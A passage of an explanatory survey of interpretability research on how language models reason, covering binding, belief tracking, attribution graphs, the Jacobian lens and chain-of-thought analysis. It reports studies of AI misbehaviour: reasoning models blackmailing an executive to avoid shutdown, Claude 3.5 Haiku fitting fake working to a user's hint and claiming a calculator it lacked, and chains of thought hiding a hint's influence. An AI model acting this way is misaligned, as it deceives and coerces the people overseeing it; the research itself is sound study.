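score(i) = blurred peak around the remembered position + bonus if i contains the word in the question + bonus if the pointer leads to i

The formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to Gemma's actual probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A purely positional account that puts all the probability on one exact group scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from spreading it evenly over all groups. A blurred positional signal alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, and is a fairer baseline for judging how much the other two mechanisms add.

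These results extend the binding-ID account to longer lists and to questions about any member of a group. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) extends the work on binding to the attention heads involved in retrieving several entities at once.

### Who believes what

In stories about beliefs, the answer also depends on what a character could have seen. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses stories in which, for example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and Carla then fills an opaque cup with coffee. If neither can see the other, Carla believes that the cup contains coffee, and the right answer to what she believes the bottle contains is "unknown".

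The researchers tested their explanation with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching that starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm:

1. They write down an algorithm with named variables, such as "which drink in the story is the answer: the first or the second".
2. They run the algorithm on two stories and set one variable in the original run to its value from the other run. This gives a predicted answer.
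3. They make the corresponding change in the model, by copying the activation that supposedly holds the variable.
4. They count how often the model's answer matches the prediction. This share is called interchange intervention accuracy.

The test is most convincing when the predicted answer differs from the normal answers to both stories. For example, suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In the original story, the answer is coffee, the second drink. In the other story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. Copying an activation from that story into the original should produce "beer", the original's first drink, if the activation holds only "the first drink", and "tea" if it holds the drink itself.

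In Llama 3 70B, copying the last token's activation produced "beer" between layers 34 and 52 and "tea" after layer 56. The model therefore seems to work out which drink it needs before it fetches the word. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. The model keeps one copy of a reference next to the information it may need later, and moves another copy to the place where the question arises. Attention then matches the two and retrieves the information. Similar experiments located the earlier steps:

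| Layers | Proposed step |
|---|---|
| 20–34 | The characters and objects carry their order in the story |
| 33–38 | Each drink's token also carries the order of its character and object |
| By 34 | The last token has the order of the character and object in the question |
| 34–52 | The last token holds the order of the right drink |
| 52–56 | The model looks back at that drink and retrieves the word |

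Some stories also state that one character can observe the other. The researchers patched activations from a story where the character could see the other into one where the character could not, and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. Patching only the sentence about visibility worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching only the question and the tokens after it worked after layer 31. Between those layers, they had to patch both. This would be expected if the model matches a reference in the visibility sentence with a copy in the question, because changing only one creates a mismatch. Prakash and colleagues think this lookback retrieves information that identifies the observed character, but this is less certain.

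Each experiment used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly. The researchers found supporting evidence in Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 405B, and on BigToM, another set of stories. But the right answer in the basic template is either the true contents or "unknown", so the template tests whether the model tracks who knows what. That is easier than tracking a mistaken belief, such as a character's belief that an object is still in its old place after it was moved in their absence. The stories also have just two characters, and the order-based references resemble the positional mechanism, which became unreliable in longer lists, so stories with more characters may need other mechanisms as well.

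The same kind of matching also explains how a model recalls who loves pie, so the lookback is not specific to beliefs. This does not settle whether models have separate neurons for social reasoning.

### Causal and abductive reasoning

Few mechanistic studies examine causal reasoning, and almost none examine abductive reasoning, the search for the best explanation. *Causal Interventions on Causal Paths* (2024) examines causal reasoning in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, from the syntax of a sentence to its meaning. The more recent *Causal Tongue-Tie* uses probes for the direction of cause and effect. Neither paper identifies a circuit that other researchers have confirmed in several large models, as they have for binding.

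*Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, lists circuit-level research as future work. It proposes using patching and probes to find which heads are active when a model generates possible explanations and which are active when it evaluates them, then comparing the results with circuits for deduction and induction.

Such experiments are hard to design even for simple cases. If my lawn is wet and the neighbour's is dry, the sprinkler is a good explanation; if both are wet, rain is better. Prompts describing these two cases can differ in one word, so a researcher could patch activations between them, but this might only locate the attention heads that carry "dry" to the end of the prompt. To show that the model compares explanations, the researcher would also need to find where it represents rain and the sprinkler as candidates, then change how well one fits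 the evidence without changing how well the other does.

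## Tracing features through a deployed model

The circuits for logic and binding consist mostly of attention heads. Patching can show that a head matters for the difference between two prompts, but it reveals little about what else the head does or what the vectors it moves represent. Researchers also have to suspect a step in advance, because patching requires two prompts that differ in that step. Single neurons are hard to interpret too, probably because of superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

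*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, presents a method for breaking a model's computation on a single prompt into smaller parts. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024.

### Building an attribution graph

Whereas a sparse autoencoder represents activations, a transcoder imitates a computation. It reads the input to an MLP and uses a few features to predict the output. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one:

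predicted MLP output at layer L = sum, over all features in layers 1 to L, of (feature's activation × its output vector for layer L)

Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for active features. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, such as passages about Texas. They then trace a prompt as follows:

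1. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features. Where the predictions differ from the real MLP outputs, they add the difference back as an error node, which has no interpretation.
2. They fix each head's attention pattern, so that it attends to the same tokens as in the real run.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
4. They prune the graph, keeping only the features and connections with the most influence on the output.
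5. They group similar features by hand, for instance all those related to Texas.
6. They suppress or swap groups of features in the real model and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

The second step makes the third one simple. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a multiplication:

contribution = activation of the first feature × weight between the two

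Suppose a Dallas feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a Texas feature, so it contributes 1.5 to the Texas feature's input. If the word "state" contributes 0.4 and an error node contributes −0.2, the total input is 1.7.

Cross-layer features also shorten the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced this chain with features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the real model builds up the signal layer by layer, the graph doesn't show this.

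Error nodes ensure that the replacement model gives the same output as the real model on the traced prompt, but the two may still work differently. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore hypotheses, and the sixth step is the main evidence for them. Changes in the answer are stronger evidence than changes in other features, because the intervention technique guarantees some of the predicted feature changes.

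### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, while the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Both groups then promote "Austin". Dallas also connects directly to Austin, so the model uses both the two-step route and a shortcut.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital left the Texas features largely unaffected but led to answers that were not capitals. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Some replacements that were not US states needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because they fit less naturally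 into the rest of the circuit.

The direct connection from Dallas to Austin also means that a model can both reason and take a shortcut on the same question.

### Adding 36 and 59

To interpret the features for addition, the researchers recorded their activations on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. On "36+59", the graph has two main paths:

- The approximate path combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and gives a sum near 92.
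- The last-digit path combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and gives a sum ending in 5.

Together they give 95. The features resemble the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B, and Ameisen and colleagues also consider them compatible with the clock account.

When asked how it got the answer, Haiku wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for its answer in that conversation had the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, which is a different process from learning to add.

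The feature for 6 + 9 also works outside arithmetic problems. In a list of academic references, it helped the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. That year is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, so the final digits being added are 6 and 9. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The graph does not show how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

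### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, which suggests that candidate rhymes were represented in advance rather than found only at the end of the line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like", which sets up the comparison.

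Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break led the model to write a line ending in "habit". Steering towards "green" also changed the last word, but only when the researchers did it at the line break. When they added the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. It usually rewrote the line to suit the new ending instead of just replacing the last word.

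The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

### Diagnoses and unknown names

One case comes close to abductive reasoning. The researchers gave Haiku a prompt about a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, abdominal pain, a headache and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. Features for the symptoms in the prompt activated features for pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy complication that the prompt does not name. The pre-eclampsia features then activated features for other signs of the condition. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Haiku instead suggested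 asking about decreased appetite, which fits those disorders.

So the model represented two candidate explanations, and one of them determined its question. It is less clear whether the model compared how well they fit the symptoms. In a similar case about a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, Haiku proposed asking about chest pain, which would help distinguish two heart conditions, but Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the model had weighed one condition against the other.

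Haiku also has a mechanism for declining to answer. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it could not find such a person. Features that represent being unable to answer seem to be active by default whenever a user asks a question. When the question is about a familiar name such as Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress these default features, and the model answers "basketball". Activating the known-entity features on the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport.

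The same mechanism may explain some invented answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one he did not write. Some known-entity features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognised his name, although it had not learned which papers he wrote. Suppressing these features eventually made the model decline to answer. But activating the features for unknown names did not make it decline the question about Jordan. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than normal activations. The researchers conclude they found only part of the mechanism.

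### Working fitted to a hint

In another test, Haiku had to calculate cos(23423), which it cannot do directly, and multiply the result by 5. The user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. In the graph, the 4 from the user's hint and the 5 from the next step combined to produce 0.8, so the model had worked backwards from the user's answer.

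Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. Changing the suggested answer also changed the written working, which consistently ended at the new number. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, the model calculated the square root of 64 and reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

With no hint, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no real calculation. That finding is weaker, because the calculation could be in a part of the model that the graph does not capture. The graphs also do not explain why the model relied on the hint when it was given one.

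### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes chosen from that quarter, and even their graphs cover only a small part of what the model does. The transcoder's predictions of Haiku's MLP outputs have a normalised error of 21.7%, and a large error node can end a path before it reaches a recognisable source.

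Fixed attention patterns are a more systematic gap, because the graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended there. This would leave out much of the explanation for the logic circuits described earlier, where finding the right rule is its own step. The gap also affects simple prompts, such as asking for the opposite of "small". Haiku uses largely the same features to find the answer in English, French and Chinese, and replacing the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt made it give a synonym in all three languages. But the antonym features seem to work mainly by changing where heads attend, so the graph misses the central step from "small" to "large".

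The researchers call their cases existence proofs. The swap from Texas to California is good evidence that Haiku used an intermediate state on that question, but it does not establish how many two-step questions the model solves this way, or how often its explanations misdescribe its method. The figure of a quarter measures how often the researchers' method worked, not how often a mechanism occurs. As the poems show, researchers also cannot count the failures as cases where the mechanism was absent. To estimate frequency, they would need to choose a set of questions in advance and run the same test on each.

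### Tracing state capitals with neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced ordinary MLP neurons instead of learned features in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose weights are public. They used 50 questions about state capitals.

Earlier comparisons favoured learned features partly because they used the MLP's output vector, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' individual activations, which made circuits about 100 times smaller on a test of subject–verb agreement. They also used a different attribution method, RelP, which treats nonlinear operations as linear around the given input and needs only one backward pass. With both changes, about 200 neurons achieved almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, comparable with features from sparse autoencoders.

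For the question about Dallas, the method found 257 influential neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, naming a capital, and saying "Austin". These match the groups in Haiku, although the model and units of analysis differ. Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the two Texas neurons made it name the capitals of other states.

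They then tested one neuron on all 50 questions. It responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. In most cases, changing its activation could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron therefore has a consistent role in the second step. They did not run an equivalent test of the first step, from the city to the state, across the whole set.

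Finding a two-step circuit of this kind evidently does not require learned features. Using neurons also avoids training a transcoder, and it leaves no error nodes because neurons are part of the model itself. But neurons are not always easy to interpret. One of the two neurons in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one of those for "Austin" promotes words ending in "un". RelP also fixes attention patterns when it calculates influence, so it shares that limitation.

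The comparison between neurons and cross-layer transcoders remains open. Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoder features clearly outperformed neurons, but they selected neurons by how active they were. Arora and colleagues object that a fair test would apply the same gradient-based tracing to both. Their measurements compare neurons with sparse autoencoders, not cross-layer transcoders, and cover grammar rather than reasoning.

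### Intermediate steps as words the model could say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for intermediate steps in newer Claude models with a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens. Unlike the logit lens, it allows for changes in coordinates between layers. It estimates how a small change at a middle layer affects the last layer, at the same token and all later ones, and averages this over 1,000 texts:

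lens(activation) = softmax(output matrix × normalise(J × activation))

J is the matrix of average effects for that layer. If J leaves every activation unchanged, the result is the logit lens. Averaging is meant to find concepts that the model could put into words in many contexts, not just the word it is about to write. Each single-token word in the vocabulary has its own vector at each layer.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors in the activations and left everything else alone, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. They tested such swaps on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and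 Opus 4.5.

Such a swap might work only because the vector for "ant" already contains some of the answer, 6. The same is true of swapping Texas for California. To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate step with swapping the answer directly. Swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier in the layers, which suggests that the model uses that step before it has worked out the answer.

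They then found the intermediate step in another way, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same concept. A combination of 25 lens vectors accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance of the resulting direction. They call this the J-space component. On 90 questions, they swapped this component and the remainder separately:

| What the researchers swapped | Answer followed the swap |
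|---|---|
| The lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| J-space component | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space component kept at its original value | 6% |

Most of what a probe picks up about an intermediate step may therefore have little direct influence on the answer. This could help explain why intervening along a probe's direction often has weak effects.

The lens can also show the order of several steps. On "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in Opus 4.5 one after another, as the calculation requires, and patching took effect at the same depths. But in another test, swaps of number words often failed. The model may calculate with small numbers elsewhere, or represent them in a form that the word vectors do not match.

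A concept can appear in the lens without affecting how the model performs the task. When the model was asked to name an author after a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the same swap, although "Spanish" appeared in the lens about as often as in the author task.

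In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at each token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was likely to say next. The strongest version reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to almost zero, but hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions or judgements of sentiment. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing the steps down reduces the model's need to hold them in the J-space.

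They compare the J-space to the workspace in neuroscience's global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when many brain processes can use it at once. They take no position on whether the models have subjective experience. Anthropic writes in its public summary that without the J-space Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", but the results were mixed across tasks and don't support a claim that strong.

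Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains replies that the company invited from outside experts, including two who helped develop the workspace theory. Those two, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they wrote their reply over several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, and that the study was still changing at the time, partly in response to their questions. Their reply is therefore expert criticism that helped shape the study, not an independent replication of it.

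*J-Space*, an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies the lens to a small example on an open model. It concludes that the findings do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences. The claim about reasoning is easier to test because researchers can repeat the swaps on any model with public weights.

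## Reasoning written out step by step

A model that writes out its reasoning spreads its computation over the text as well as its layers. To calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, it has to compute 21, 42 and 49 in successive layers of a single pass. If it first writes "4 + 17 = 21", then 21 is part of the input to the next pass, where attention heads in any layer can read it.

Pan and colleagues describe an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which writing out steps helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic. It made little difference on questions about knowledge or common sense, where later steps depend less on earlier ones.

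Patching a single token covers only part of the computation in a chain of thought. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied chains that averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, and the model made a separate pass through 48 layers to produce each token. Models also usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so one prompt can lead to many different chains, and a patch that changes one word can change everything after it. Researchers have responded either by choosing problems whose steps always come in the same order or by studying whole sentences instead of tokens.

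### A fixed chain in Llama 2

*How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tests Llama 2 7B on problems with fixed steps. The problems use invented categories so that the model cannot rely on stored facts. In one prompt, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and the model must say whether Max is bright. Given worked examples, the model copies "Max is a lempus" and "Lempuses are tumpuses", concludes "Max is a tumpus", copies "Tumpuses are bright" and concludes "Max is bright".

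The researchers divided this into ten subtasks: five for choosing what to write next, three for copying a statement and two for drawing a conclusion. They expected each kind of subtask to have its own circuit, but the important attention heads largely overlapped. The heads they had selected for drawing conclusions could also do the choosing and copying. The model kept over 90% of its accuracy with about 400 of its 1,024 heads when the researchers replaced the outputs of the rest with averages. Hong and colleagues found a much smaller set of 13 heads in Gemma-2-9B, although those explained only the first word of a proof.

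The model's computation seemed to change about halfway through its 32 layers. Probes that classified whether the prompt related two categories did best between layers 10 and 15, and all the heads that wrote the answer were in layer 16 or later. However, linear probes failed at the classification, and the four-layer networks that succeeded may have computed some of the relation themselves. The researchers also identified the answer-writing heads by applying the logit lens to each head's output, which may miss heads in early layers.

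They then traced where the answer-writing heads got their information. When the model is about to write "tumpus" after "Max is a", the word is available in both the question and the sentence the model has just written, and some heads read it from each. The model used its written steps mainly when it was drawing a conclusion or about to draw one, whereas it copied statements from the question. Some heads also took the right word from the worked examples, where it played a different role.

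Llama 2 uses information from both its own written steps and the question. Dutta and colleagues looked for these pathways without disabling any of them, because other components may compensate for a disabled one. Their result shows that several pathways exist, but not how much the answer depends on each.

### Regenerating a chain from one sentence

Resampling measures how much a model's final answer depends on a sentence in its chain of thought, without looking inside the model. Researchers cut the chain just before the sentence, let the model continue many times, and compare the final answers with those it gives when the sentence is kept. If the answers hardly change, the sentence had little effect on them.

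A replacement sentence often has the same meaning as the original, which would make any sentence seem unimportant. Bogdan and colleagues therefore counted only replacements with a different meaning, as judged by a separate language model that compares sentences. They defined

importance = KL(answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with the original sentence)

The KL divergence is 0 if the two sets of answers have the same distribution, and grows as the distributions become more different. Suppose the model answers 19 in 80% of continuations with the original sentence and in 30% without it, and otherwise answers 20. The sentence's importance is then 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.2) = 0.58.

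They applied this to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained on reasoning written by the larger DeepSeek-R1. From 1,000 competition mathematics problems, they picked 10 that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they generated one correct and one incorrect chain of reasoning. They sampled 100 continuations at every sentence, or about 14,400 for a chain of average length.

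In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. The model first calculates 20 by counting four bits for each of the five digits. In sentence 13, it switches to converting the number to decimal, which leads to the correct answer. The share of continuations that reached 19 had been falling over the preceding sentences, but it rose sharply after sentence 13.

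An older method misses this turning point. It interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once. After sentence 13, the model has a plan but has not yet done the conversion, so it still answers incorrectly. The choice of method changes which sentences look important:

| Method | Sentences with the highest scores |
|---|---|
| Forcing an immediate answer | Calculations |
| Resampling the rest of the chain | Plans and expressions of doubt, including backtracking |
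| Measuring attention from later sentences | Plans, expressions of doubt and self-checks |

Calculations may score low in resampling because the plan already determines them. If the model has decided to convert 66666 to decimal, it will probably write the same calculation again if the text is cut before that point and regenerated. The low score doesn't mean that the model could reach its answer without the calculation.

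The last row of the table comes from attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, which Bogdan and colleagues call receiver heads. Their evidence for these heads is weaker. The attention a sentence received correlated at only 0.22 with its effect on later sentences in the resampling experiments, and attention also depended on the sentence's position. When the researchers ablated 512 receiver heads, over a quarter of all the heads in the model, accuracy on 32 problems fell from 64% to 28%. Ablating 512 other heads in the same layers reduced it to 37%. The difference was small when they ablated 256 heads. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than others but are not a compact circuit for reasoning.

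The researchers also blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how this changed the model's predictions for each later sentence. On the binary problem, this test showed that the decision to recheck "20 bits" influenced the discovery that the two answers disagree, which in turn influenced the explanation of the error. This is the closest the study comes to a circuit for a chain of thought, although models do not normally run with a sentence hidden from them.

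Plans and doubts were also important in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applies the attention method to a smaller Qwen model and also reports that many of the highest-scoring sentences concern planning or self-reflection. This supports the attention result but doesn't test how the sentences affect the answer.

### Sentences that come back

A model may also restate a deleted idea a few sentences later, so deleting it once may not be enough. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled until the idea stayed out of the chain, and they call the number of attempts the idea's resilience. They measured the idea's importance only on chains where it was completely absent.

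Researchers used a scenario in which an AI assistant reads in a company's emails that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down. For each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, they took 20 reasoning chains that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation, such as a declaration that the model's survival comes first, stopped reappearing after one to four attempts to remove them. Removing them had almost no effect on the decision (an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003), while plans for the blackmail mattered more. The simpler measure from *Thought Anchors* had made all kinds of sentence seem about equally important.

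The blackmail therefore doesn't seem to depend on the model writing that it wants to survive. Macar and colleagues don't rule out self-preservation, since a model could represent such a goal internally without stating it.

Macar and colleagues also compared ways of editing a chain of thought. Earlier studies often inserted handwritten sentences and treated a small effect as evidence that the model ignores its written reasoning. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that, for example, expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other chains barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that the model had produced at that point in the chain had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail.

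This suggests that the earlier studies underestimated how much models depend on their written steps. However, the model's own sentences may contain details that the handwritten ones lack. The two kinds of sentence also differed less in their immediate effects than in their final ones. In the blackmail scenario, 67% of the model's own sentences and 65% of the handwritten ones led the model to change its plan in the text that followed.

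### Features for reflection

Resampling identifies influential sentences but doesn't show what makes a model write them. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, used sparse autoencoders to look for an internal cause. They noticed that reasoning models consistently use words associated with human reasoning, and hypothesised that these words mark moments of reasoning inside the model, so they selected features that were active specifically on such words.

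Other researchers select the features whose activity differs most between reasoning and ordinary text. They report that steering with these features makes models reason longer and more confidently. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* cites the work of Galichin and colleagues among the studies that found interpretable directions that can be used for steering.

Both ways of selecting features can pick out vocabulary instead of reasoning. A feature that responds to "wait" will be more active in chains of thought, and amplifying it may simply make the model write "wait" more often. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a mathematical reason to expect such features. A sparse autoencoder minimises an error plus a penalty on its active features:

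‖activation − reconstruction‖² + λ · (sum of the features' absolute values)

In the simplified case where features are perpendicular, the penalty reduces each feature's activation by λ/2 and sets any activation smaller than λ/2 to zero. Suppose a recurring cue such as "wait" contributes 3 in one direction, while the rest of the reasoning contributes 0.3 in each of 100 other directions. Both parts have the same length, since √(100 × 0.3²) = 3. With λ = 1, the penalty reduces the cue to 2.5 and removes the rest of the reasoning.

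Ma and colleagues then tested features in six models. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. When they inserted a few of the words that most activate a feature into ordinary text, between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, counting weak effects. In the three main models, only 23% to 66% of the features responded strongly.

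The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to test the features that did not respond to inserted words. For each feature, the model generated a hypothesis about what the feature detected. It then tried to write text without reasoning that would activate the feature, and to paraphrase reasoning so that the feature would stay inactive. It classified none of the 248 features examined as tracking reasoning. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of explanations.

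Ma and colleagues also tested the autoencoder that Galichin and colleagues had trained for a DeepSeek model. Inserted words activated 77 of its 100 selected features when the reasoning came from mathematics problems, and 59 when it came from general questions. Ma and colleagues selected these features themselves, so the results don't directly test the ones in the earlier paper. But the earlier paper chose its features because they respond to particular words, so they seem at least as open to the objection.

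They also steered Gemma-3-12B with the three highest-ranked features and measured its accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

| Feature amplified | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| First | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Second | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Third | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The paper's abstract calls these changes minimal, but two of the features greatly reduced accuracy on the science questions, so they clearly affect the model without improving its reasoning.

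The strict criteria require a feature to respond to reasoning in any wording and to stay inactive on ordinary text that merely sounds like reasoning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a model could spread its representation of reasoning over many features, none of which would meet the criteria.

The distinction between vocabulary and reasoning is also less clear in written chains than in a single pass, because the model reads its own words. *Thought Anchors* cites *s1* (2025), a study of longer reasoning, as evidence that sentences beginning with "Wait" make a model revisit its conclusions and answer more accurately. Ma and colleagues take the same study as evidence that a change of wording can raise scores without engaging any reasoning mechanism. A feature that only produces the word "wait" could therefore trigger a useful check without explaining how the model carries it out.

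### What reasoning training adds

Developers often train reasoning models in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written solutions. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own solutions, and training reinforces those that reach the right answer. Researchers disagree about whether this training builds new circuits or teaches the model when to use abilities it already has. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* reviews the evidence on both sides.

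Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning solve more problems than their base models on the first attempt, but that the base models catch up when both get many attempts. The training may therefore mostly raise the likelihood of good solutions that the base models could already find.

Studies of activations also support this view. Ward and colleagues (2025) found that a base model already contains directions for backtracking. Venhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that base models have the basic reasoning skills and that reasoning models learn when to use them. In another study, Ward and colleagues induced reasoning in a base model with an adapter that changes each weight matrix in only a single direction. Other researchers found that the layers most important for mathematics stay the same after training.

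By contrast, Park and colleagues (2025) compared circuits before and after training. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's output, added many new attention heads to the circuits. Reinforcement learning activated far fewer and kept changing which ones were active. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning can produce solutions that the base model did not generate.

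These results conflict less if fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do different things. In controlled experiments described in the survey, reinforcement learning helped models solve new kinds of problems when fine-tuning had first taught them the individual skills, but not when it had taught them complete solutions. Reinforcement learning may therefore combine skills learned in an earlier stage. The survey, published in 2026, concludes that base models have the abilities and that reinforcement learning teaches the models when to use them. The evidence it reviews supports that conclusion better for reinforcement learning than for fine-tuning.

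What counts as "new" is also unclear. A head that joins a circuit after training may have done something similar before on other tasks. Finding a backtracking direction in a base model does not show that the model uses it to catch mistakes.

Bogdan and colleagues compared receiver heads in distilled and base models, with mixed results. In the distilled Qwen model, the sentences that attracted the most attention from these heads got 1.8 times as much as in the base model, which suggests that training sharpened this attention. The Llama models showed no such difference.

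### Checking answers and recognising gaps in knowledge

To backtrack usefully, a model needs some indication that its answer is wrong. According to the same survey, linear probes in certain layers can detect whether an answer is correct, and this information is closely related to when models reflect on their work. But a correctness probe may partly detect how hard the problem is, so its accuracy alone doesn't show that the model is checking its answer. Other studies extracted steering vectors that increase or reduce reflection.

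When models check their answers in their written reasoning, the checks often change little. The survey describes a study by Kang and colleagues (2025) in which reflection mostly confirmed the answer a model already had, although training on reasoning chains that contain reflection improved the model's first attempts. Similarly, *Thought Anchors* found that self-checks attracted a lot of attention but had little effect on the final answer. Expressions of doubt, which include actual changes of direction, had a larger effect.

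In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi and colleagues (2025) suggest why small models can add correctly yet miss an error in a written sum. In the four models they studied, the attention heads that detect errors mainly check whether the numbers in a solution match on the surface. They do this in the middle layers, before the later layers have computed the correct result. A similar problem occurs in two-hop questions when the model identifies the bridge entity too late.

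Recognising a gap in one's knowledge is another form of meta-reasoning. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) used sparse autoencoders to find directions that indicate whether a model recognises a name, such as an athlete's or a film's. Steering along these directions could make the model refuse questions about people it recognised, or invent facts about people it did not. The known-entity features in Claude 3.5 Haiku work similarly. Both mechanisms detect whether a name is familiar, which is simpler than assessing whether an argument is sound.

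### Whether the steps reflect the computation

Written steps can influence a model's answer without fully explaining how the model reached it. To study what a chain of thought leaves out, Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as that a professor thinks the answer is B. They found 40 questions where the hint raised the probability of the suggested answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the hint.

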